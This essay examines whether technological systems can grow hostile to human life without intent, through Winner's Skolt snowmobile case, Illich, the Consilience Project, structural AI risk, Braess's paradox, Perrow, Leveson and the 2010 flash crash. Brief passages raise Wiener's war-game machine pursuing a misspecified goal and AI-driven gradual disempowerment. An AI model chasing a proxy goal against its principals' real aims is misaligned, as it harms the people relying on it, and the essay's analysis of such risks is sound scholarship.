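# Can technological systems become hostile to human life without anyone intending it?

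## The claim, its origins and the argument in steps

In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, who herd reindeer in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland, gave up their dogsleds and skis for snowmobiles because the machines made herding faster. Their herds soon shrank, many families sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society became a hierarchical one. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) retells the case from Pertti Pelto's fieldwork and observes that the Skolts chose the snowmobile but neither chose nor intended what followed.

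The case is a small example of a general claim. Technologies that people build and run for narrow goals can together damage the conditions that people and ecosystems need, without anyone wanting this and without any part failing. "Hostile" here means less fit for human life, and implies no ill will in the machines or the people who run them. Writers have made the claim about cars, hospitals, pesticides, social media and artificial intelligence, and the harm they mean ranges from a specific injury in one community to the end of human life.

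### Basic terms

"Technology" is a loose word, and its meaning has broadened. Winner compared two editions of Webster's dictionary and found that the word meant systematic knowledge of the industrial arts in 1909, but by 1961 covered all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. He proposed to separate apparatus, meaning the physical devices, from technique and organisation. The claim concerns all three together, so it applies to technological systems, meaning machines together with the firms, rules, infrastructure and users that keep them running. For the Skolts, the system included the snowmobile, the cash needed to buy and maintain it, and the annual roundup, which herders could now complete in a single operation. The snowmobile did what its buyers wanted, but the new roundup ended the close winter contact between herders and animals and let tame reindeer go wild.

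An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, and the people downstream bear the cost. That cost appears in neither the factory's accounts nor the price of its goods. Internalising an externality means making whoever causes the cost pay for it or prevent it.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they value. Governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for how well a society is doing, and schools use test scores for learning. People use proxies because what they value is hard to measure, so they may not notice when the proxy improves but what they value does not.

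Feedback occurs when the effects of a process alter the process itself. Reinforcing feedback makes a change grow. The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, argued that motor vehicles had created more distance than they helped people to cross. People who live further from work and shops then need vehicles more, which reinforces the change. Correcting feedback pushes a process back towards a desired state, as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. It works only if the signal arrives in time and somebody can act on it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. Unsold bottles pile up, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener likened the problem to locomotor ataxia,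 a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

### Where the idea came from

The English writer Samuel Butler gave an early version of the claim in 1863, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to humans as animals are shaped by natural selection. The letter is satirical, but its point about dependence is serious. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this could not be done, that would prove human servitude had already begun. He thought the servitude would be painless. People would live under the machines much as horses and dogs live under people, and probably better than before, because machines need human labour to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler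 thus treated dependence and harm as separate matters, which later writers have sometimes confused.

Wiener thought that Butler's prediction had gained force by 1960, because machines now handled some thinking and communication as well as power. He added the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal. If a machine learns to conduct war by playing a war game, and the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, it may secure "a nominal victory on points" while the country fails to survive. The machine would not have malfunctioned or acted from malice. Wiener warned that when a machine works too fast for anyone to interrupt it, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they desire.

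The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had meanwhile widened the subject beyond machines. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he wrote about "technique", by which he meant all the methods people adopt for the sake of efficiency in any field, including administration and politics. He argued that technique had come to follow its own laws.

Illich added an argument about scale. He held that every tool or institution has a natural size, beyond which it first frustrates its own purpose and then threatens society. He thought one way growth could destroy a society was by making the milieu "hostile". Medicine was his main example. It passed a first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. It passed a second in the mid-1950s, when in his view it had begun to create new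 kinds of disease, such as drug-resistant infections, and to spend its effort on prolonging sick lives. The first watershed rests on something doctors could count, but the second is much harder to check because Illich also held that no quantitative standard could add up harms such as suffering, loneliness and illusion.

Winner preferred to speak of "technological drift", and rejected the idea that technology moves towards one fixed end. In his account, many technologies, each the product of a narrow range of considerations, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates. People then adapt to the new conditions piece by piece, and these partial adaptations add up to results that nobody chose. He also pointed out that this uncertainty is not new, as Solon of Athens had already warned that nobody can tell how an action will end. The claim about technology would be true but of little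 interest if it amounted only to Solon's warning.

### The thesis of *Development in Progress*

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *Development in Progress*, an essay from the Consilience Project, which publishes work on risks to civilisation. It concerns the "progress narrative", the widespread belief that innovation, markets and scientific institutions generally improve human life. The Consilience Project calls the present idea of progress immature, comparing it to a child who cannot yet see past his own aims. It argues that societies count a change as progress when it improves a few measures, chiefly of economic and military growth, and that pursuing progress in this sense often harms whatever those measures leave out.

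Measurement is part of the explanation. Science observes the world from outside and usually studies complex wholes through their parts. This works well for blood pressure but much less well for meaning, friendship or the health of a whole person. The Consilience Project argues that no finite set of measurements adds up to health, since someone with perfect test results may still be addicted to a smartphone. Institutions therefore rely on proxies, and rewards come to depend on those proxies. Companies that spend money on preventing side effects lose ground to companies that don't. The law should restrain the companies that don't, but they lobby the people who write it.

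Dependence on technology makes the problem worse. Many farms could not stay in business without pesticides, for example, so people put up with the residues. Side effects also grow as tools become more powerful and spread faster. The Consilience Project expects damage to the biosphere that "either destroys or significantly degrades civilization" if the present course continues.

The essay proposes a stricter test of progress, under which a change should count only if the people who make it systematically look for its externalities and internalise them as far as they reasonably can. It does not call for a return to an earlier way of life. It acknowledges the value of central heating, anaesthetics and a world without smallpox, and it treats advanced technology as a likely part of any successful future.

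The mechanism seems plausible, and most of its parts are older than the essay. The claim about frequency is weaker. The Consilience Project holds that harms are "the norm rather than the exception", and supports this with cases such as leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and the many consequences of synthetic fertiliser. Cases chosen because they went badly cannot show how often technologies go badly. Estimating that would require something closer to a random sample of innovations, with benefits and harms recorded for each. The Consilience Project accuses defenders of progress of cherry-picking their evidence, and its own list is open to the same complaint, although it concedes that its counter-examples do not settle the question.

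### The argument in four steps

Without the rhetoric, the writers above supply the parts of a fairly compact argument. It has four premises.

1. Harm can arise from a whole technological system without a faulty part or a bad motive.
2. Hard pursuit of a narrow goal damages what the goal omits.
3. Competition and dependence keep the system running after people know of the harm.
4. What the goal omits includes things that human life needs.

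The premise about faultless systems is the easiest to support because it is only a claim about what is possible, so one sound case is enough. In that case, though, no part of the system can be at fault. The Consilience Project reports that manufacturers often knew about the side effects of their products long before the public did, and that some hid or destroyed the evidence. Even there, presumably, nobody wanted the injuries for their own sake. But a company that conceals a known danger is a faulty part in any ordinary sense, so we can learn little from its record about what happens when everyone behaves decently.

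The premise about narrow goals describes a tendency with exceptions. By Illich|'s own account, early twentieth-century medicine pursued narrow aims, such as germ-free water and insulin for diabetics, with large gains and little damage. Pursuing a narrow goal does harm only when some further condition holds. For example, the goal might draw on the same limited resource as something it leaves out, or the pursuit might continue well past the point where the proxy stops tracking what people value. Wiener|'s bottle factory illustrates the second condition, because output is a good proxy for profit only until the customers run out.

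Without the premise about competition and dependence, the argument would describe only temporary mistakes, because people would notice the harm, trace it and stop. The premise is that noticing the harm is not enough, and Butler's remark about machines that nobody can now destroy is an early form of it. A farmer who knows what pesticides do may still be unable to give them up while competitors keep using them. How long such a trap lasts is a factual question, and some traps do end. Governments banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars, though the last country to do so acted only in 2021, a century after the discovery that lead stops engine knock.

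The remaining premise is that the omitted things include some that human life needs, and how much the damage matters depends on which ones. A narrow goal leaves out almost everything, including much that people could lose without great harm. But people need clean water, fertile soil and a tolerable climate to survive. They also need trust, companionship and a sense of purpose to live well, though they can survive without these for a long time. Evidence that a technology erodes companionship therefore supports a different conclusion from evidence that it poisons the water.

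Together, the premises go well beyond Solon. They describe harm that falls specifically on whatever the goal leaves out and that persists after it is discovered. If they hold, a technological system can become hostile to human life and remain so without anybody intending it. They do not establish that any particular system has done this. Because they do not cover benefits, they also cannot show by themselves that a system does more harm than good.

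### Three versions of the conclusion

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from people who defend or attack conclusions of different strength.

The weak version is that technological systems cause serious particular harms that nobody intended. Supporting it requires well-documented cases in which a causal chain runs from the ordinary operation of a system to a large injury, and in which the system continued for some time after people understood what it was doing. The Skolt case only partly meets this standard. Nobody intended the outcome and the machines worked, so the case illustrates the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Winner gives the strain of the mechanised roundups on pregnant reindeer only as a possible cause of the fall in fertility, and the families who adapted well gained washing machines, telephones and chain saws.

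The middle version is that such systems make human life worse on balance. Neither a list of harmful cases nor a list of benefits can settle this. Testing it requires comparing gains and losses across the same population and estimating how those people would have lived without the technology. It also requires judging how much a longer life counts against a lonelier one, and whether to include losses to animals or future people. The Consilience Project disputes the usual evidence of improvement in life expectancy, poverty, education and violence. Even if all its objections succeeded, they would leave the balance uncertain rather than show decline. And if Illich was right that the worst losses cannot be measured, then measurement cannot settle the middle version either way.

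The strong version is that technological systems could make human life impossible. Since this has never happened, the evidence has to concern mechanisms. A defender must describe a process that would destroy the conditions for survival everywhere, even for people who take no part in it, and explain why every attempt to correct it would fail or come too late. *Development in Progress* comes close to this version when it says that humanity is unlikely to survive the present kind of innovation. The Consilience Project gives the general reason that uncontrolled exponential development on a finite planet must eventually break the biosphere. This is a forecast of catastrophe, but it does not show how a broken biosphere would kill everyone. The essay also holds that a more mature kind of progress could still change the course.

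Another obstacle, which Butler noticed in 1863, is that machines that depend on people for their upkeep would fare badly if the people disappeared. A system that sickens its own workers and customers will tend to break down before it kills them all, unless the damage is slow to appear or impossible to reverse. Butler thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. The strong version of the claim now depends on a similar possibility, that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

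## What "hostile" means when nobody intends harm

A neighbour, an air raid and a desert can all be hostile, but in different senses. The neighbour's hostility is an attitude of dislike for the people next door, whom he would be glad to see suffer. An air raid is behaviour aimed at causing harm, even if the pilot feels nothing about the people below. A desert is hostile because it lacks the water and shade people need to live.

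Hostile behaviour and hostile feelings can exist separately. A homing torpedo has no feelings, but it follows a ship when the ship turns, so its behaviour is directed at causing harm. A man can also hate his neighbours for decades without acting on it.

The claim about technological systems needs only the sense of "hostile" that applies to a desert, because its premises concern how a system affects people's living conditions. This kind of hostility depends on the creature, since the deep sea is hostile to people but not to fish. It also comes in degrees, as when dirty air makes a city less fit for human life long before the city becomes uninhabitable. Finally, it concerns lasting conditions. Falling off a ladder injures a man but doesn't make his surroundings hostile, because they are no worse afterwards.

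The word "hostile" still suggests an enemy. Readers who take it that way may reject the claim because machines have no motives, or accept it because companies are greedy. Both reactions mostly miss the claim, which is about harm that nobody intends.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

A person intends a harm if the harm is his goal or his means of reaching it. One way to check is to imagine that the harm had not happened and ask whether his plan would have failed. Suppose a factory manager pours waste into a river to save the cost of treating it, and the fish die. He would have saved just as much money if the fish had lived, so he did not intend their deaths. If he had wanted to ruin a fishing company downstream, he would have intended their deaths, because his plan would have worked only if the fish died.

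Foreseeing a harm means believing it will happen. The manager who only wants to save money may know that the fish will die, or he may have no idea. Either way, he doesn't intend their deaths. If he has no idea, he doesn't foresee them either.

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gives several reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions will do. They may lack the knowledge, or they may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they look no further, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Later writers, and at times Merton himself, used "unintended" as if it meant "unanticipated". That usage leaves out harms that people foresaw and accepted, which matter here because the argument depends on systems that keep running after people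 know of the damage.

A system with millions of users will have some who intend harm, such as the people who have used cars as murder weapons, so "nobody intends it" cannot be literally true. More exactly, a system's harm is unintended if nearly all of it would remain without the people who want the harm or use it as a means.

By this definition, a harm usually still counts as unintended if the makers of a product knew about it and hid it. A company that hides its test results wants sales, and would be pleased to learn that the product was safe after all. It does intend the deception, which is wrong in itself and often makes the harm larger, because customers and regulators cannot react to a danger they have not heard of. A concealed harm can therefore show that damage may continue without anybody wanting it, but not that it can arise in a faultless system.

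Some people would draw the line between intended and unintended harm elsewhere. English criminal law, for example, lets a jury find that a defendant intended a death if he knew that his actions were virtually certain to cause it. But it would be strange to say that the planners of a national road network intend road deaths just because they know that some users will die.

The narrower definition leaves the question of blame open. Parvin and Pollock argue in *Unintended by Design* (2020) that the phrase "unintended consequences" serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes "unintended" to mean "nobody's fault". A manager who never asked where his waste would go did not intend the damage, but he was negligent, and the people downstream have good reason to blame him.

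### Accident, misuse and structure

Many writers on artificial intelligence have divided its risks into misuse, where people use a technology unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step before the harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, the European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. This helped to turn a crisis in which many of the decisions were defensive into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

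Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural. A structural risk can be recognised by asking what would happen if a single person behaved differently. A misuse risk falls if the malicious person loses access to the technology, and an accident risk falls if an engineer takes more care, but a structural risk stays roughly the same whichever individual behaves better. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

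One event can have several kinds of cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A more cautious engineer might have prevented this death, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressures. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and her co-author accept that the categories overlap and that a separate class of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

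Harm with structural causes can still be intended. Railway schedules may help explain why millions of soldiers were at war in 1914, but the soldiers fired their guns in order to kill. The claim about hostile systems covers only structural harm that nobody needs to intend.

The labels also affect whom people blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That makes "structural" as easy to abuse as "unintended", because some people usually have more power than others to change a structure. Uber's managers, for example, could have changed the incentives their engineers faced.

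### Four test cases

Landmines can leave a field unfit for farming for decades after a war, which makes the field hostile in the relevant sense. But the soldiers who laid them needed them to maim people, even if they did not have farmers in mind, so a minefield is a poor example of harm that nobody intended.

Cigarettes are a mixed case, because the large tobacco companies intended to addict smokers, but foresaw and hid the cancer without intending it. In 2006 a US federal court found that the companies had lied for decades about the dangers of smoking and had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Addiction was a means to profit, because customers who could easily stop would have bought less, whereas cancer reduced sales by shortening customers' lives. Most of the damage falls on the smoker's own body, although smoke in a shared home or office also worsens the surroundings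 of nonsmokers.

The car fits the claim best. Cars are for transport, and no driver or manufacturer would lose anything if exhaust fumes became harmless overnight. Yet even cars in good working order pollute the air everybody breathes. Drunk and reckless drivers cause some road deaths, but the air would be much the same without them.

An avalanche on a wild mountain is dangerous, but nobody intends it and no technological system causes it. If a ski company has cleared the forest that held the snow in place, an avalanche there buries people in the same way, but the company's lifts, pistes and customers are part of the explanation.

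### Whether tools are neutral

A common reply is that tools are neutral. A knife can peel an orange or kill a person, and on this view only the person holding it deserves praise or blame. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended this view at length, under the slogan that people kill and guns do not.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reduces Pitt's argument to two premises: if artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the artefacts, and people cannot do this. Pitt asks readers to find the value in the plans for a road bridge. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in them marks the height as a moral matter and the depth as mere engineering. It is also unclear whose values would count, since a university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige while a player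 sees it as a step towards a professional career.

Pitt chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner. In 1980 Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had built unusually low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them the Black passengers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but Winner's broader point does not depend on it, since a design can favour some ways of living whether or not anyone planned it to. He also described the mechanical tomato harvester, which suited large farms and helped drive small growers out of business, though he did not think anyone had plotted that result.

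Miller replies to Pitt that an artefact can embody a value that most people fail to notice. For example, the bars that divide some city benches into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but many passers-by don't notice this. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification.

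Miller's test works well for the bench, but it would miss most of the harms that matter here. An exhaust pipe has a good reason to exist, so it contains no objectionable value by this test, but its fumes are just as bad to breathe. The Moses story, even if true, wouldn't support the claim that technology can become hostile unintentionally, because Moses would have intended the exclusion. That claim requires only that some designs make some outcomes more likely. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* gives the example that people have smothered relatives with pillows, but guns are much more biased towards killing. Pitt could accept this and still hold that guns contain no values.

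Blaming the users does not reduce the harm either. A driver who lives ten miles from work in a place without buses could leave the car at home and lose the job, but the air would not measurably improve. Miller limits the debate to material objects and sets aside comprehensive systems such as cities and state bureaucracies, but many of the effects appear only at the level of those systems. *On Guns and other Devices* compares whole societies, and one where guns circulate freely differs from one with strict controls even if the guns are identical. So technological systems could become hostile even if the neutrality thesis is true.

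### The objection that the claim is too vague

A more serious objection is that the claim is too vague to be true or false. The best material for this objection comes from the cultural historian Leo Marx. In *Technology* (2010), he calls technology a "hazardous concept", by which he means that the word misleads people.

One difficulty is that nobody can say where a technology ends. The engine and the chassis are the core of car technology, which surely also includes the factories, engineers, shareholders and repair shops. But Marx asks whether it includes the road builders, the glass and rubber industries, the mines that supply raw materials, and the oil industry, which probably outgrew the car industry at one point. He thinks estimating the impact of all this on society is a bit like estimating the impact of the skeleton on the human body.

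Marx also objects to sentences in which machines do things, such as the stock generalisation that the cotton-picking machine transformed farming in the American South and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. This leaves out the people who owned land and machinery. They decided to replace workers, within particular economic and political relations, and a machine cannot make such a decision. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," Marx writes. In *Technology and the Objectivity of Values*, Pitt likewise denies that technology is a thing in itself. He defines it as humanity at work in the world, and counts social systems among its tools.

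If technology is defined that broadly, the claim seems to mean only that human activity sometimes harms humans, and nothing could refute it. Almost every harm that people cause involves some tool or method, so almost any harm would confirm it. Benefits would not count against it, because the damage might be elsewhere or yet to come. Nobody could compare societies with and without technology, since every known society has some. Words such as "emergent" also raise the suspicion that a claim can't be refuted.

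This seems correct as an objection to claims about technology in general. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* partly defends broad terms, on the ground that nobody can make sense of modern history without notions such as modernisation and rationalisation. That may be so, but a notion that helps describe a period can still be too loose to support a testable claim about harm.

The objection is weaker against claims about particular systems. Marx himself lists what a nineteenth-century railway required: tracks and stations, a company with a great deal of capital, engineering knowledge, a trained workforce, and rules such as standard gauges and time zones. Such a list could go on indefinitely, but an investigator only needs the parts that matter to the question. A study of exhaust fumes, for example, has to include engines and fuel but can probably leave out shareholders.

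A machine can cause something without being an agent, just as a drought can cause a famine. Marx's warning still matters for how people describe the cause, because an account of the cotton picker, unlike one of a drought, has to include human decisions.

### What a testable claim specifies

A claim that a technological system harms human life becomes testable when it specifies five things:

1. The system, meaning which machines, organisations, rules and users, and in which places.
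2. The condition of life that it affects, described so that an observer could tell whether it had got worse.
3. The mechanism, meaning the steps from the system's normal operation to the damage.
4. The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system or with less of it.
5. The period, meaning when the damage should begin and by when it should be visible.

The mechanism distinguishes the claim from a complaint about faulty products and predicts intermediate steps that an investigator can look for. The baseline is usually the hardest part to supply.

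The Consilience Project offers a sentence to practise on. In an essay on how technologies shape values, it writes that cars "disconnected people from the local economy and community". This could mean many things, and one testable version would be:

Between 1950 and 1990, private cars and the roads, parking rules and zoning that served them reduced the number of shops, clinics and jobs that Americans without a car could reach within half an hour. Shops and employers moved to sites that suited drivers, while bus companies lost passengers and cut routes, so access fell further in metropolitan areas where car ownership rose quickly than in similar areas where it rose slowly.

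This claim may be false. It would be hard to defend if access held steady, if access fell just as far where few people bought cars, or if the shops moved out before the drivers did. It is also much narrower than the original claim, since it leaves out exhaust fumes, friendship and everything that drivers gained, each of which would need a separate claim.

Several other sentences in the essay fail the test. The Consilience Project says that the widespread adoption of new technologies "always has unintended consequences", which is true of almost any large undertaking and doesn't mention harm. It suggests that smartphones and the technologies around them have changed human behaviour more profoundly in two decades than perhaps any earlier technology, religion or empire did in the same time, but it gives no scale for comparing their effects. It also says that designers must stop treating technology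 as neutral "if humanity is to survive", but it doesn't say by when.

The essay's narrower examples are easier to test because each links a specific technology to a specific effect. Researchers could test the claim that satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction by comparing regular users with similar people who find their own way. The essay also reports a correlation between the availability of bathroom scales and increases in anorexia. Scales could contribute to the illness by making weight visible and easy to obsess over. But fashion, advertising and medical diagnosis may have changed over the same years, so the correlation is weak evidence unless someone can compare similar groups with and without scales.

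The essay's account of the plough runs from farming to women's lower status, then to new religions and eventually the industrial revolution. Nobody could test the whole chain, but economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested part of it in 2013. They found that descendants of societies that had traditionally farmed with ploughs held less equal views about the sexes, and that fewer of the women did paid work or took part in politics.

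## When a harm is emergent and systemic

The premise that a whole system can do harm without a faulty part or a bad motive is about emergent harm, which arises from how the parts of a system interact and which no part produces alone. Systemic harm, by contrast, spreads through or weakens a system that many people depend on, such as a power grid. If managers rob their bank and its collapse causes other banks to fail, the harm is systemic, but its cause is theft. Two medicines that are safe separately but poison a patient who takes both cause emergent harm, but only to that patient. The argument about technology mainly concerns harm that is both emergent and systemic.

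### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the more modest notion of emergence its usual definition. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls it an "innocent form of emergence". A system's property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating their interactions step by step. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau illustrates this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. The rules can be very short, yet often the only way to learn what a pattern will look like after a thousand steps is to run them all.

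Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. His main candidate is consciousness, since he thinks someone who knew every physical fact about a brain still could not deduce what its owner feels.

The claim about technology requires only weak emergence. A traffic jam, for example, consists only of vehicles, roads and drivers, and a sufficiently patient observer could work out how it formed. If the claim required strong emergence, it would be untestable, because a testable claim has to specify a mechanism and nobody could trace the mechanism of a strongly emergent harm from the system's parts.

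### A new road that makes every journey longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road slows every driver down. In a common version of the example, 4,000 drivers travel from a town to a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and continues on a motorway, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order.

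The drivers will split evenly, because if one route were busier it would also be slower, and some drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, the journey takes

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The authorities then build a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. It is so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both motorways. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which still beats the motorway's 45. Every driver therefore does best to take both narrow roads, whatever the others do, and the journey takes

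4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. If all 4,000 drivers agreed to ignore the link, their journeys would take 65 minutes again, but any one driver could then cut that to about 40 minutes by breaking the agreement.

The cause is an externality. The first driver to use the link saves 25 minutes. He also adds a hundredth of a minute to the journey of each of the 2,000 drivers already on the second narrow road, a total delay of 20 minutes. At this point the link does slightly more good than harm. As more drivers follow, each saves less and delays more people. The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40.

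The outcome also depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the same link would shorten journeys from 55 minutes to 40. It lengthens them only with more than 3,000 drivers, so an engineer who tested it in light traffic would find nothing wrong.

Bedau might not count this as weak emergence, since a few lines of arithmetic give the result without a simulation. But the arithmetic has to include how the drivers respond to one another, and nobody could work out the 80-minute travel time by inspecting one road or one driver. The roads carry traffic as designed and every driver sensibly picks the fastest route, so the example establishes the premise about faultless systems. However, it is a simplified model, and the harm is only a 15-minute delay.

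### Perrow, Leveson and accidents without failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow wanted to know why some real systems have accidents that nobody foresees. He developed his answer, normal accident theory, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It rests on two properties of a system:

- Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand.
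- Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene.

Perrow regarded universities as complex but loosely coupled. They are full of unplanned interactions, but a problem in one part, such as a cancelled lecture, rarely spreads to the others. He argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called this a system accident. He also called it a "normal accident" because it is inherent in the system's design, however rarely it happens.

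Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Engineers had installed zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

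Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that accidents can happen without anything breaking, whereas Perrow's generally begin with a breakage. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a chemical reactor in England in which a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it responded as programmed. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the atmosphere.

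Each component, including the software, had done what its specification required. A more reliable computer would have frozen the controls just as faithfully.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test whether a single valve is reliable, that is, whether it does what its specification requires. But it makes no sense to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. In *Safety-III* (2026), she gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but not equally safe. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify the states that a system must never enter, then use equipment, procedures, management and regulation to keep it out of them.

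This makes her more hopeful than Perrow. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson call his conclusion "overly pessimistic". They accept his argument that backup devices can make matters worse, but object that backups are the only remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Some precautions, such as lifeboats, work even when nobody has predicted the cause of an accident.

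Leveson offers some evidence for this optimism in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She reports a comparison in which separate expert teams used different methods to find hazards in the same part of a fertiliser plant, without knowing that an incident had later occurred there. One team used HAZOP, a standard method of looking for deviations from intended operation. That team recommended 436 actions but did not identify a missing safety function that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team used STPA, a method based on Leveson's theory, and anticipated the causes of the fire with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the result, though she also asks for more comparisons.

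The disagreement with Perrow is narrower than it first appears. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, and that complex, tightly coupled designs are often more efficient, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable could be true of a system that nobody is willing to simplify, even if a safer design exists. On Leveson's view, emergent harm is often preventable. If it persists anyway, part of the reason must be the pressures on the people who could prevent it.

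### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of interactions that moved too fast for the people in charge to control. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in less than an hour. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their reconstruction that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

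Markets were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as the Kansas firm Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the passages that TraderPlanet reproduced, and the firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. It used an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

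The same firm had made a sale of that size before. According to the regulators' findings, quoted in Financial Planning, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They do not usually hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell too. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. Euromoney's *Securities trading* compares this to a game of hot potato. The rapid trading raised volume, which the algorithm used as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster just as other buyers were disappearing.

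At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems had paused because of the sudden price movements, and some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes, which dealers post at absurd prices and never expect anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

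The main share indices were already down more than 4% on the day when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the regulators' summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Many of the almost 8,000 securities traded that day fell by similar amounts, some by as much as 15%. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' pre-crash prices. Investors who had sold at less extreme losses had to bear them.

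Critics doubted that the order could have caused so much damage, because it made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract and less than 9% of trading while it was running. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. His large sell orders made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

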